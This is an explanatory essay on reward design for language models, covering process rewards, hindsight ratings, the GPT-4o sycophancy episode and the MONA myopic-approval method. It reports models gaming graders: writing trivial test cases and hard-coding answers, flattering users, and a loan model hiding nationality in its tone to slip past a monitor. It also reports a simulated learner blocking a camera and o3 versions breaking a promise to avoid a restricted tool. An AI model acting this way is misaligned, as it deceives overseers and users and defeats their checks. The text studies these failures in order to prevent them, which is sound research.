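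Cheng and colleagues trained a model that initially averaged 39.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average fell to about 30% when the reward was the sum of the step scores. It rose to 49.3% when the reward was the minimum step score, compared with 48.3% when only correct final answers were rewarded. The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the minimum with rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out any later decline.

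Training with the minimum alone led to such a decline. After about 270 training steps, the model began to write replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model graded each step without information about whether anything would follow, and it gave these empty openings high scores. Using the minimum removes the reward for adding steps, but it adds no reward for finishing. If a trainer in the corridor gave +1 for every step in either direction, the lowest reward would be +1 whether the learner entered the goal or went back and forth forever.

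Some other ways of adjusting the scores made solutions too short. When Cheng and colleagues compared each step with the average step in other solutions, the model learned to put everything into a single large step. Checking final answers did not always keep training stable. In a run that doubled the weight of the step scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still passed the check, and training collapsed within five updates.

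### Rewarding progress

Another fix is to reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, as Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress*. They estimate this chance by having a model complete the solution many times from the same point and counting how often it succeeds.

Suppose a model starts with a 40% chance of solving a problem. It restates the question, which leaves the chance at 40%, then finds the key equation, which raises it to 70%, and then solves the problem. If the reward were the chance of success after each step, the model would receive 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and could collect another 0.4 for every further restatement. If the reward is the change in that chance, the model receives 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and restating the question earns nothing. The intermediate chances cancel when the changes are added, so the total is always the final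 result minus the starting chance. A detour therefore can't increase the total, and the same cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe.

Setlur and colleagues observed the first problem in practice. Models rewarded based on a strong model's chance of success learned to rephrase the question without answering it. The strong model could still solve the rephrased question, so these models were in a similar position to the summing learner in the corridor whose trainer sent perfect action values.

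The *prover*, the model that completes the solutions, is difficult to choose. If the prover is the model in training, the extra reward has no effect, because an ordinary update based on final answers already credits each step with its advantage. If the prover is very weak or very strong, it fails or succeeds whichever step it continues from, so its results don't help distinguish good steps from bad ones.

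One solution is to let the prover make several attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose one step leaves a 10% chance of success and another leaves 30%. With four attempts, the chances become 34% and 76%, a much clearer difference. With 32 attempts, they become 97% and almost 100%, and the difference nearly disappears. In the experiments, four attempts worked best for searching among possible solutions. The prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

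During training, Setlur and colleagues added the progress reward to the reward for the final answer. Each step received credit for its own progress and for the final answer, but not for progress in later steps. Their models needed about a fifth to a sixth as much data as models rewarded only for final answers, and ended up more than six percentage points more accurate.

Later work has used the same idea to produce labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step positive if it raises the estimated chance of success from the previous step by enough to pass a threshold. A low threshold lets in more steps that contribute little. People checked 450 of the labels and corrected 46.

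Asking a grader directly whether a step was useful seems less reliable. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model graded the steps of systems that search for information before answering a question, and a second model graded 500 samples by the same written criteria. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models' agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where they had to decide whether a step provided new and useful information. Counting successful continuations avoids this judgement but requires a way to check whether each one succeeded.

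## When the trainer cannot yet see the consequences

A program can check the answer to a mathematical problem as soon as the solution ends, but advice takes longer to prove right or wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot which laptop to buy, or how to reply to an angry sister, usually rates the answer before acting on it. If she misjudges the outcome, the learner copies her error of foresight. Neither a delay model nor a higher discount factor will help if she never comes back to report what actually happened, such as the laptop's battery running out by noon.

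### Two replies to one customer

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) score a shopping chatbot by what the customer ends up with. The score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature she needs. If her purchase has the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price she paid, so the best possible score is 1.

Suppose a customer needs a laptop that runs all day on one charge. The shop has only one that she can afford, and its listing doesn't give the battery life. Thirty percent of similar laptops last all day. If the reply is that this one will, she becomes 90% sure of it and buys the laptop. If the reply is instead that the battery life isn't listed and that many similar laptops fall short, she buys nothing.

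| Reply | Score she expects | Average score in the end |
|---|---|---|
| "It lasts all day" | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 |
| "The listing doesn't say" | 0 | 0 |

The first reply gets a higher rating when customers rate the chatbot by the score they expect, but the second gets a higher rating on average when they wait until they have used the laptop. Training on the immediate ratings would teach the chatbot to make the unfounded claim. Collecting more immediate ratings would not help, because every customer who believes the claim makes the same mistake.

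Hindsight ratings have a different weakness because they depend partly on luck. Three buyers in ten get a good laptop, so a comparison between one buyer and one non-buyer favours the misleading reply 30% of the time. After ten purchases, the chance that the misleading reply is still ahead on average falls to about 5%. A designer who switches to hindsight ratings therefore needs more of them, but she can expect them to favour the better reply once she has enough.

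### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

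OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared that week, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, and this update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The first explanation describes such ratings as a regular part of OpenAI's training, so the update may have increased their influence rather than introduced them.

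OpenAI knows at first hand what it changed, when, and how its tests came out, but its explanation of the sycophancy is more tentative. In what it called an early assessment, it said several changes "may have played a part". It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the shift worse. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account describes trying to train the same update without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to find out how much that signal mattered.

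The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. If people approve of flattery when they receive it, such a test won't show that anything is wrong. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

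The case is only partly an error of foresight. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, before much of the advice could have had consequences. Some of the trouble must already have been visible, perhaps because people tire of repeated flattery even if it pleases them at first.

In the first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight, but it did not explain how it would measure this. Most of the changes in the second account concern the review before release. OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy, giving its expert testers more say, and blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures make it more likely that someone will catch a bad update, but users still rate replies before they know the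 consequences.

### Approval compared with later benefit

The GPT-4o case can't show how far approval and benefit diverge, because OpenAI published no measure of benefit. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both in three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic replies, compared with the critical ones, on two seven-point scales:

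| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also rated their likelihood of using the same source again 13% higher. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

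A designer who trained on the quality ratings would therefore get a chatbot that makes people less inclined to apologise. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the comparison chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. So some of the difference may come from the criticism, which can make people less confident even when they were right. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

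Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with both problems by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People assigned a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But over the three weeks, they reported being slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

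The difference is small, and people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent no less time with others. Still, we would expect this pattern if session ratings don't capture harm that develops slowly. A person who rates each conversation highly has no reason to connect it with a duller dinner with friends two weeks later. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so giving users a choice would not remove the problem.

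*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared user ratings with signs of harm in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. A program classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It flagged those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming his theory that strangers were persecuting him or by writing an intimate message for him to send. All three kinds of flagged conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

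The program also looked for signs that harm had already happened. When users had acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below average, probably because many of these users expressed regret. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to complain that it didn't sound like them. But when users had come to believe something false, the share stayed above average. Waiting for the consequences makes a rating more accurate only if the person notices them and connects them with the advice.

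These comparisons are between different conversations, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People also choose which conversations to rate, and the classifier made mistakes. The worst cases are also so rare that they would barely affect an average rating across all conversations. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000.

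### Showing the rater what happened

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to tell the rater how things turned out before she gives her rating. Letting real people suffer from bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical, so their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the outcome:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about some products. The chatbot can see all their features, but she can't.
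2. She buys one of the products or decides against them all.
3. A *world model*, a program that predicts consequences, works out what she gets, such as a television without the resolution she needed.
4. A rater who knows this outcome compares the service with that of another conversation and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of replies that the rater preferred.

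The method changes whose beliefs the rating depends on. Let U(s) be how well the customer's purchase serves her if the facts are s. Then

immediate value = sum over s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability the world model assigns to it. In the laptop example, b is 90% for a good battery and P should be 30%. The chatbot can raise b by making a confident claim, but the claim has no effect on P as long as the world model doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as evidence. The chatbot can then improve its score only by helping the customer choose better.

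Liang and colleagues tested this on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the main training, a language model, not people, served as the customer, the rater and the world model. When the rater judged immediately, the shopping chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose during training, while the real value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had a resolution that neither had. When the rater saw outcomes before judging, satisfaction and real value rose together.

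They then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, which differed in the kind of rating used in training. Each participant received a requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
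| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have found almost no difference between the two chatbots. The result also suggests that honesty need not reduce approval much, which should matter to a company that fears losing users. But the shopping was imaginary, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and participants were told plainly whether the product met the requirement. Someone who has followed advice about her sister will not learn as clearly whether the advice was good.

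The main drawback is that the learner inherits the simulator's errors. Suppose the world model wrongly has 60% of laptops with no listed battery life lasting all day. The unfounded assurance then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and beats the honest reply. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot can't gain by distorting a world model that ignores what it says, but it will still learn the wrong behavior from a mistaken one, and the same error will recur with every simulated customer. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

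### Scoring whole conversations

Some consequences of a reply appear later in the same conversation. Someone who asks for help with a speech may prefer an instant draft to a question about the audience, but the question could save three rounds of corrections. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes that people compare entire conversations rather than single replies, and it provides a method for learning from these comparisons, called Multi-turn Preference Optimization.

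Comparing whole conversations makes credit assignment noisier. A comparison of two ten-reply conversations is a single judgement about twenty replies. If nine replies in the losing conversation were good and one was terrible, the learner needs many more comparisons to discover which one to change. Grading every reply, as the systems in the last section grade every step of a solution, would locate the fault, but the trainer would again be judging replies before seeing their consequences.

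Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, get round this by scoring a single reply according to the conversations it leads to. Their program takes a conversation up to that reply, simulates several ways in which it might continue, and averages the results:

value of a reply = average of R(whole conversation) over the simulated continuations

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score

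The task score measures how well the final product meets the user's goal, such as how closely a document matches the one she had in mind. The length is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The judge is a language model that scores qualities such as engagement between 0 and 1. Since the continuations all start from the same reply, their average reflects what that reply contributed.

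The score also avoids the loops described earlier because each conversation gets only one score. A longer conversation usually scores slightly lower, although the penalty stops growing once it reaches 1.

Wu and colleagues simulated only the next few exchanges to save computing time. In tests with one, two and three exchanges, looking further ahead generally led to better documents and more efficient conversations. They then asked 201 people to write documents with either their chatbot or one without this training. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with their chatbot, and people spent 10.4% less time.

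That training simulated users in the usual way, by instructing a language model to play a person. To test how much the choice of simulator matters, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real people's messages to chatbots won 58%.

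The first assistant had earned higher rewards in training, so its designer would have thought it was improving. Role-playing models tend to be more cooperative than people and to write tidier messages, so an assistant that has practised only with them is poorly prepared for users who ramble or lose patience. Using a larger role-playing model did not help. But the method can work. Wu and colleagues' chatbot pleased real people after practising with a role-playing model, perhaps because its tasks had a definite target. Before recruiting people, a designer can test an assistant with a simulator that was not used in its training. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse on this test, as they later did with people.

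Even an accurate simulation of the conversation stops when the conversation does. The laptop customer may thank the chatbot warmly, and a score for the whole exchange would include her thanks but not the flat battery. CollabLLM corrects ratings that leave out the next few minutes of the conversation. For consequences outside the chat, the designer needs a simulated outcome or a later report from the user.

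### Asking again later

The most direct way to include real consequences is to wait for them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice. BITE first asks for a rating when the conversation ends, if it concerns one of nine topics that often lead to action, such as travel or shopping. It then monitors the user's email. If a message on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about hotels, shares enough words with the conversation, BITE shows the user the old conversation and asks whether they would still rate it the same way.

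Eight people used it for two weeks. One of them passed ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy on to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned that the policy no longer applied and lowered her rating. In conversations rated twice, people changed their trust rating 40 times, and 32 of these changes were downward (p = 0.045). Changes in the ratings of the other four qualities were not statistically significant. With five tests and only eight people, a single result at that level could easily be due to chance.

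The study is more useful for showing the drawbacks of delayed ratings. BITE recorded 182 conversations but obtained both ratings for only 71, with an average of 44 hours between them. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations, so even these 71 may contain little about decisions with lasting effects. An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that the user followed the advice. She might have lowered her rating only because she reread the reply in a less trusting mood.

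Missing answers can hide a benefit as easily as a harm. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a chatbot that helped patients prepare for medical appointments. Straight after using it, 77% felt prepared, compared with 57% in the control group. Two weeks later, a second survey found no significant difference between the groups in whether the visit had met patients' expectations or whether they had used the topics they prepared. So few people answered that we can't tell whether the benefit had faded or the survey was too small to detect it.

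Delay also makes the answers harder to act on. If people who tried the GPT-4o update on its release had been surveyed two weeks later, OpenAI would already have withdrawn it. Follow-ups are therefore better suited to correcting a faster method than to replacing it. A designer could train on simulated outcomes and send follow-ups to a small random sample of users. If buyers reported good batteries 30% of the time when the world model had predicted 60%, she would know to lower its predictions. This would take far fewer reports than training on them directly, although missing replies could still skew the results.

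An easier option is to change the question. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies both by which the person asking for advice would most want to receive at that moment and by which would most likely help in the longer run. The second question doesn't require waiting for the consequences or simulating them. It encourages a rater to use what she already knows, for instance that a comforting reply may leave a quarrel unsettled. But her answer is still a forecast, and rewording the question can't supply missing facts, such as the battery life of a product whose listing omits it.

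## Relying on the overseer's foresight by design

Hindsight ratings help when the rater sees what really happened, but a capable learner may be able to influence what she sees. Suppose an assistant sends emails for a manager, who rates each one by the reply it gets. The assistant could end every email by asking the recipient to reply "Great, thanks!" whatever he thinks. The replies would look excellent, and her ratings would teach the assistant to keep asking for them. If she rated each email before it went out, she would see an odd request and have no reason to approve of it.

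For this reason, some safety researchers want a learner to maximise only the immediate verdict of a person who looks far ahead. They call this person the *overseer*, though a program can also fill the role. TAMER used the same arrangement to learn quickly from a few key presses, whereas these researchers aim to stop the learner from finding long-term plans that nobody understands well enough to check.

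### Approval instead of goals

Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action it expects her to rate highest. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* explains the intuition that these agents would not lie to their overseers, because the overseers would not want them to.

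Relying on the overseer's foresight is appealing partly because it makes the designer's mistakes easier to notice. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide it, since people would correct the agent. An agent with a careless overseer will merely act carelessly, and she will probably notice. However, the agent won't carry out plans too clever for the overseer to appreciate. In chess, it would play the moves she thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

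The overseer also has to choose her rating scale with care, because labels of "right" and "wrong" are a poor choice when some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a safe detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If she would instead give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to the detour and −1,000 to a fatal crossing, crossing has an expected rating of about −9, so the agent takes the detour.

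In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) discussed TAMER and COACH as possible safety methods. Many kinds of bad behaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, may take several steps to bring any reward, so a myopic learner has less reason to attempt them. But the user has to do the credit assignment, which limits the learner's ingenuity and makes the user responsible for avoiding long-term harm. She could teach a robot to do a backflip without being able to do one herself, as long as she knew which movements to reward.

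Leike and colleagues preferred a different approach, in which the user judges outcomes and the learner works out how to achieve them. They assumed that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The case for myopic learning, by contrast, depends on the worry that a capable learner may produce outcomes that people misjudge.

### The MONA objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) and tested it on language models. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a learner earns high reward in a way the designer would not want if she understood it. They were mainly concerned with *multi-step* hacks, which need at least two steps that work only in combination, such as setting an easy exam and then passing it.

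An ordinary learner in state s chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps. MONA replaces the second part with the overseer's forecast, so that the learner maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward. The *approval*, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She may do weeks of research before giving her estimate, but she must not base it on what actually happens after the action.

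In the corridor with a programmed reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, an overseer with perfect foresight would give an approval of 0.9 for the step from A to B and 0.81 for the step back. At B, the learner adds reward and approval for each action, getting 1 + 0 for entering the goal and 0 + 0.81 for going back, so it enters the goal. These totals are the action values from the original example. As with TAMER, the learner doesn't add them up over time.

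Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA finds the best policy if the forecasts are perfect. If the forecasts instead assume that an expert takes over after the current step, the learner does at least as well as the expert from every state. MONA can therefore outperform a program that only imitates the expert. Both proofs assume that training finds the action with the highest total.

They also analysed what each kind of learner has an incentive to influence. An ordinary learner choosing an action has an incentive to influence every state and reward from then until the task ends, while a MONA learner has one to influence only the current state, reward and approval. The email assistant would therefore gain nothing from a flattering reply. It could still gain by making the email look better to the manager than it is, because that would raise her approval of the current step.

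### Three tests

In each experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same reward for each step. The methods differed in whether a later reward could also strengthen an earlier action.

In the first experiment, a language model received a programming problem in plain English, wrote ten test cases for it, and then wrote code. Another model graded whether the test cases were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many test cases it passed. Suppose thorough test cases and easy ones both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the code would pass 60% of the thorough ones but all of the easy ones. For an ordinary learner, the total reward is 0.7 with thorough test cases and 1.1 with easy ones, so it writes easy ones. When a MONA learner writes test cases, only the 0.1 for correctness counts, so it has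 no reason to prefer easy ones.

This pattern held in ten training runs of each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote test cases that all had the same correct answer, which made the code trivial. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did much worse on a separate set of good test cases. The approval did not reward thoroughness, so the MONA model's better test cases presumably reflect what it already tended to write.

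The second test used invented loan applications. The correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched his cash flow only 70% of the time. The model first had to summarise the application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made nearly perfect decisions, which should have been impossible without the applicant's nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One Welsh applicant's expenses nearly equalled her income, but her summary presented the figures as favourable. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the new summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality,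 and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

The test is good evidence that two steps can learn to work together in secret, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the ordinary learner to be secretive. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results barely changed. They think the model already avoided such mentions before this training began.

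The third test used a small grid in which a learner pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the learner can block the camera's view with a box and then push in two. Pushing in one box would earn 0.9 if it took 10 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in two would earn 1.8 if it took 20. An ordinary learner therefore learned to block the camera, while one trained using MONA with accurate approval pushed in one box as intended.

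The researchers then varied how many steps ahead the learner looked and how much random error the approval contained. A longer horizon made the learner more likely to block the camera, but when the approval was inaccurate, the learner needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizon let it complete the task without blocking the camera. In a real task, a designer would have to find that horizon without being sure of noticing such a trick.

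All three tests gave the learner an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the two with language models had only two steps. The tests support the explanation of how MONA works, but they can't show how often such cheating would occur elsewhere or how much useful ability the learner would lose with MONA in a long task.

### How the overseer should look ahead

Trying out what happens next to improve the overseer's forecasts can bring the hack back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The summarising model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy picked up the hints.

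They therefore ranked six ways of constructing the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets the approval | What limits it or can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | She rejects plans that she could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the learner carries on | She rejects plans whose merits she cannot see |
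| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Traders may foresee a successful hack and forecast high reward without mentioning it |
| Finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The learner may nudge her into completing a hack |
| Lets the learner finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
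| Waits for the real result and credits earlier actions with it | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The experiments with language models used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases. This method conflicts with the advice to show raters the outcome. Seeing the outcome would correct an overseer who had believed a false promise, but in a longer task it could also lead the overseer to reward a learner that had faked the outcome. The choice depends on whether the overseer's ignorance or the learner's influence over the evidence is more dangerous.

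### The limits of the method

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their programming model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long code eventually removed the advantage of doing this. Flattery is also a single-step hack, because one reply is enough to please a user. Letting the learner explain its action may help an overseer who would otherwise miss the action's merits, but the learner could also use the explanation to persuade her to approve a bad action.

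The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and that no single step can do unacceptable harm. A step might be one click, one message or a week's work. A more capable learner can do more in one step, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning will also usually earn more reward than MONA. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues consider the lost reward acceptable when the reward may be wrong, because a plan the overseer can't understand could be either brilliant or a hack. In 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

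Removing the incentive for a multi-step hack doesn't guarantee that the learner won't carry one out, because each step of a harmful plan might happen to look best to the overseer.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when the overseer is a learned model instead of a perfect forecaster. Heath first checked the published data from the camera task, in which ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. The learned overseer consisted of two simple models, one predicting the intended behaviour and one predicting the hack, and its approval was the difference between their predictions.

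In the best run, the learner never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original data. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps instead of about a million and ran most settings only once. A learner that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Longer runs might improve the behaviour or bring the hacking back.

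### Is an email good when sent or when answered?

Richard Ngo questioned the case for myopic training in 2020, and his first objection was about performance. Suppose a manager's assistant emails a supplier to ask for a discount. If the assistant is a far-sighted learner, the manager can wait to reward it until the supplier agrees a week later, and the assistant will work out that the email deserves the credit. If it is a myopic learner, she has to predict the supplier's answer when she rates the email. Similarly, in Go, a programmer needs only a rule for determining who won, but an overseer who rates individual moves has to understand the game better than the program does.

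The second objection is that myopic training may bring back the incentives it was supposed to remove. Take any approval function M, which gives a number to every action in every state. When each action has a predictable result, a designer can convert it into a reward:

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest M available in the next state)

In the corridor, let M be the overseer's perfect ratings of 0.9, 0.81 and 1. The step from A to B then has a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, the step back has 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, and entering the goal has 1. These are the rewards the programmer originally wrote. A far-sighted learner with these rewards and a myopic learner with the ratings have the same best policy. The myopic learner may need to plan ahead to predict the ratings, so training on immediate ratings does not guarantee short-term thinking.

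The same reasoning applies to manipulation. A program might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with each paragraph too short to sway the overseer. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a good novel, she has to imagine the rest. If she imagines it in enough detail to judge it well, she may also imagine any propaganda it contains and be persuaded. If she can't imagine that much detail, she may be unable to supervise other complex work, such as designing a rocket.

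Defenders of myopic training accept that it need not produce short-term thinking. They mainly reply that small errors in approval are less likely to encourage disaster than small errors in a reward. For example, a boat-racing program that earns points for hitting targets may circle to hit the same ones repeatedly, but a person rating each turn would not approve.

This reply depends on how people judge, because the mathematics alone gives approval no advantage. In the corridor, an error of more than 0.19 is enough to cause looping in either case, whether the programmer mistakenly adds it to a far-sighted learner's reward for stepping back or the overseer mistakenly adds it to her rating of 0.81 for the same step by a myopic learner. Approval is safer only if people leave a wider margin, for instance by clearly punishing the step back instead of rating it at 0.81. Many of the trainers in earlier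 sections did punish such steps, which gives the defenders some support in simple tasks. But an overseer may have no clear opinion in a task she barely understands.

Defenders also reply that the overseer can wait for the supplier's answer before rating the email, as long as the learner does not itself pass credit back to earlier actions. Waiting recovers much of the lost performance. But if a series of actions has misled her about the final result, she will approve of every action in the series, just as a far-sighted learner would credit them all.

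### When the grader and the user disagree

Even an overseer with good foresight may end up with a learner that pursues her approval instead of the purpose behind it. As long as she approves of the right things, the learner's behavior looks the same either way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two goals apart by changing what a language model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

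The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless coding style questions, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

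These results come from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues did not test MONA, so a myopic learner might behave differently. But a learner trained with MONA still has a reason to seek approval for its current step. If the overseer approves of work that only looks correct, a learner that seeks her approval will produce such work even when it can tell that she wanted something else.
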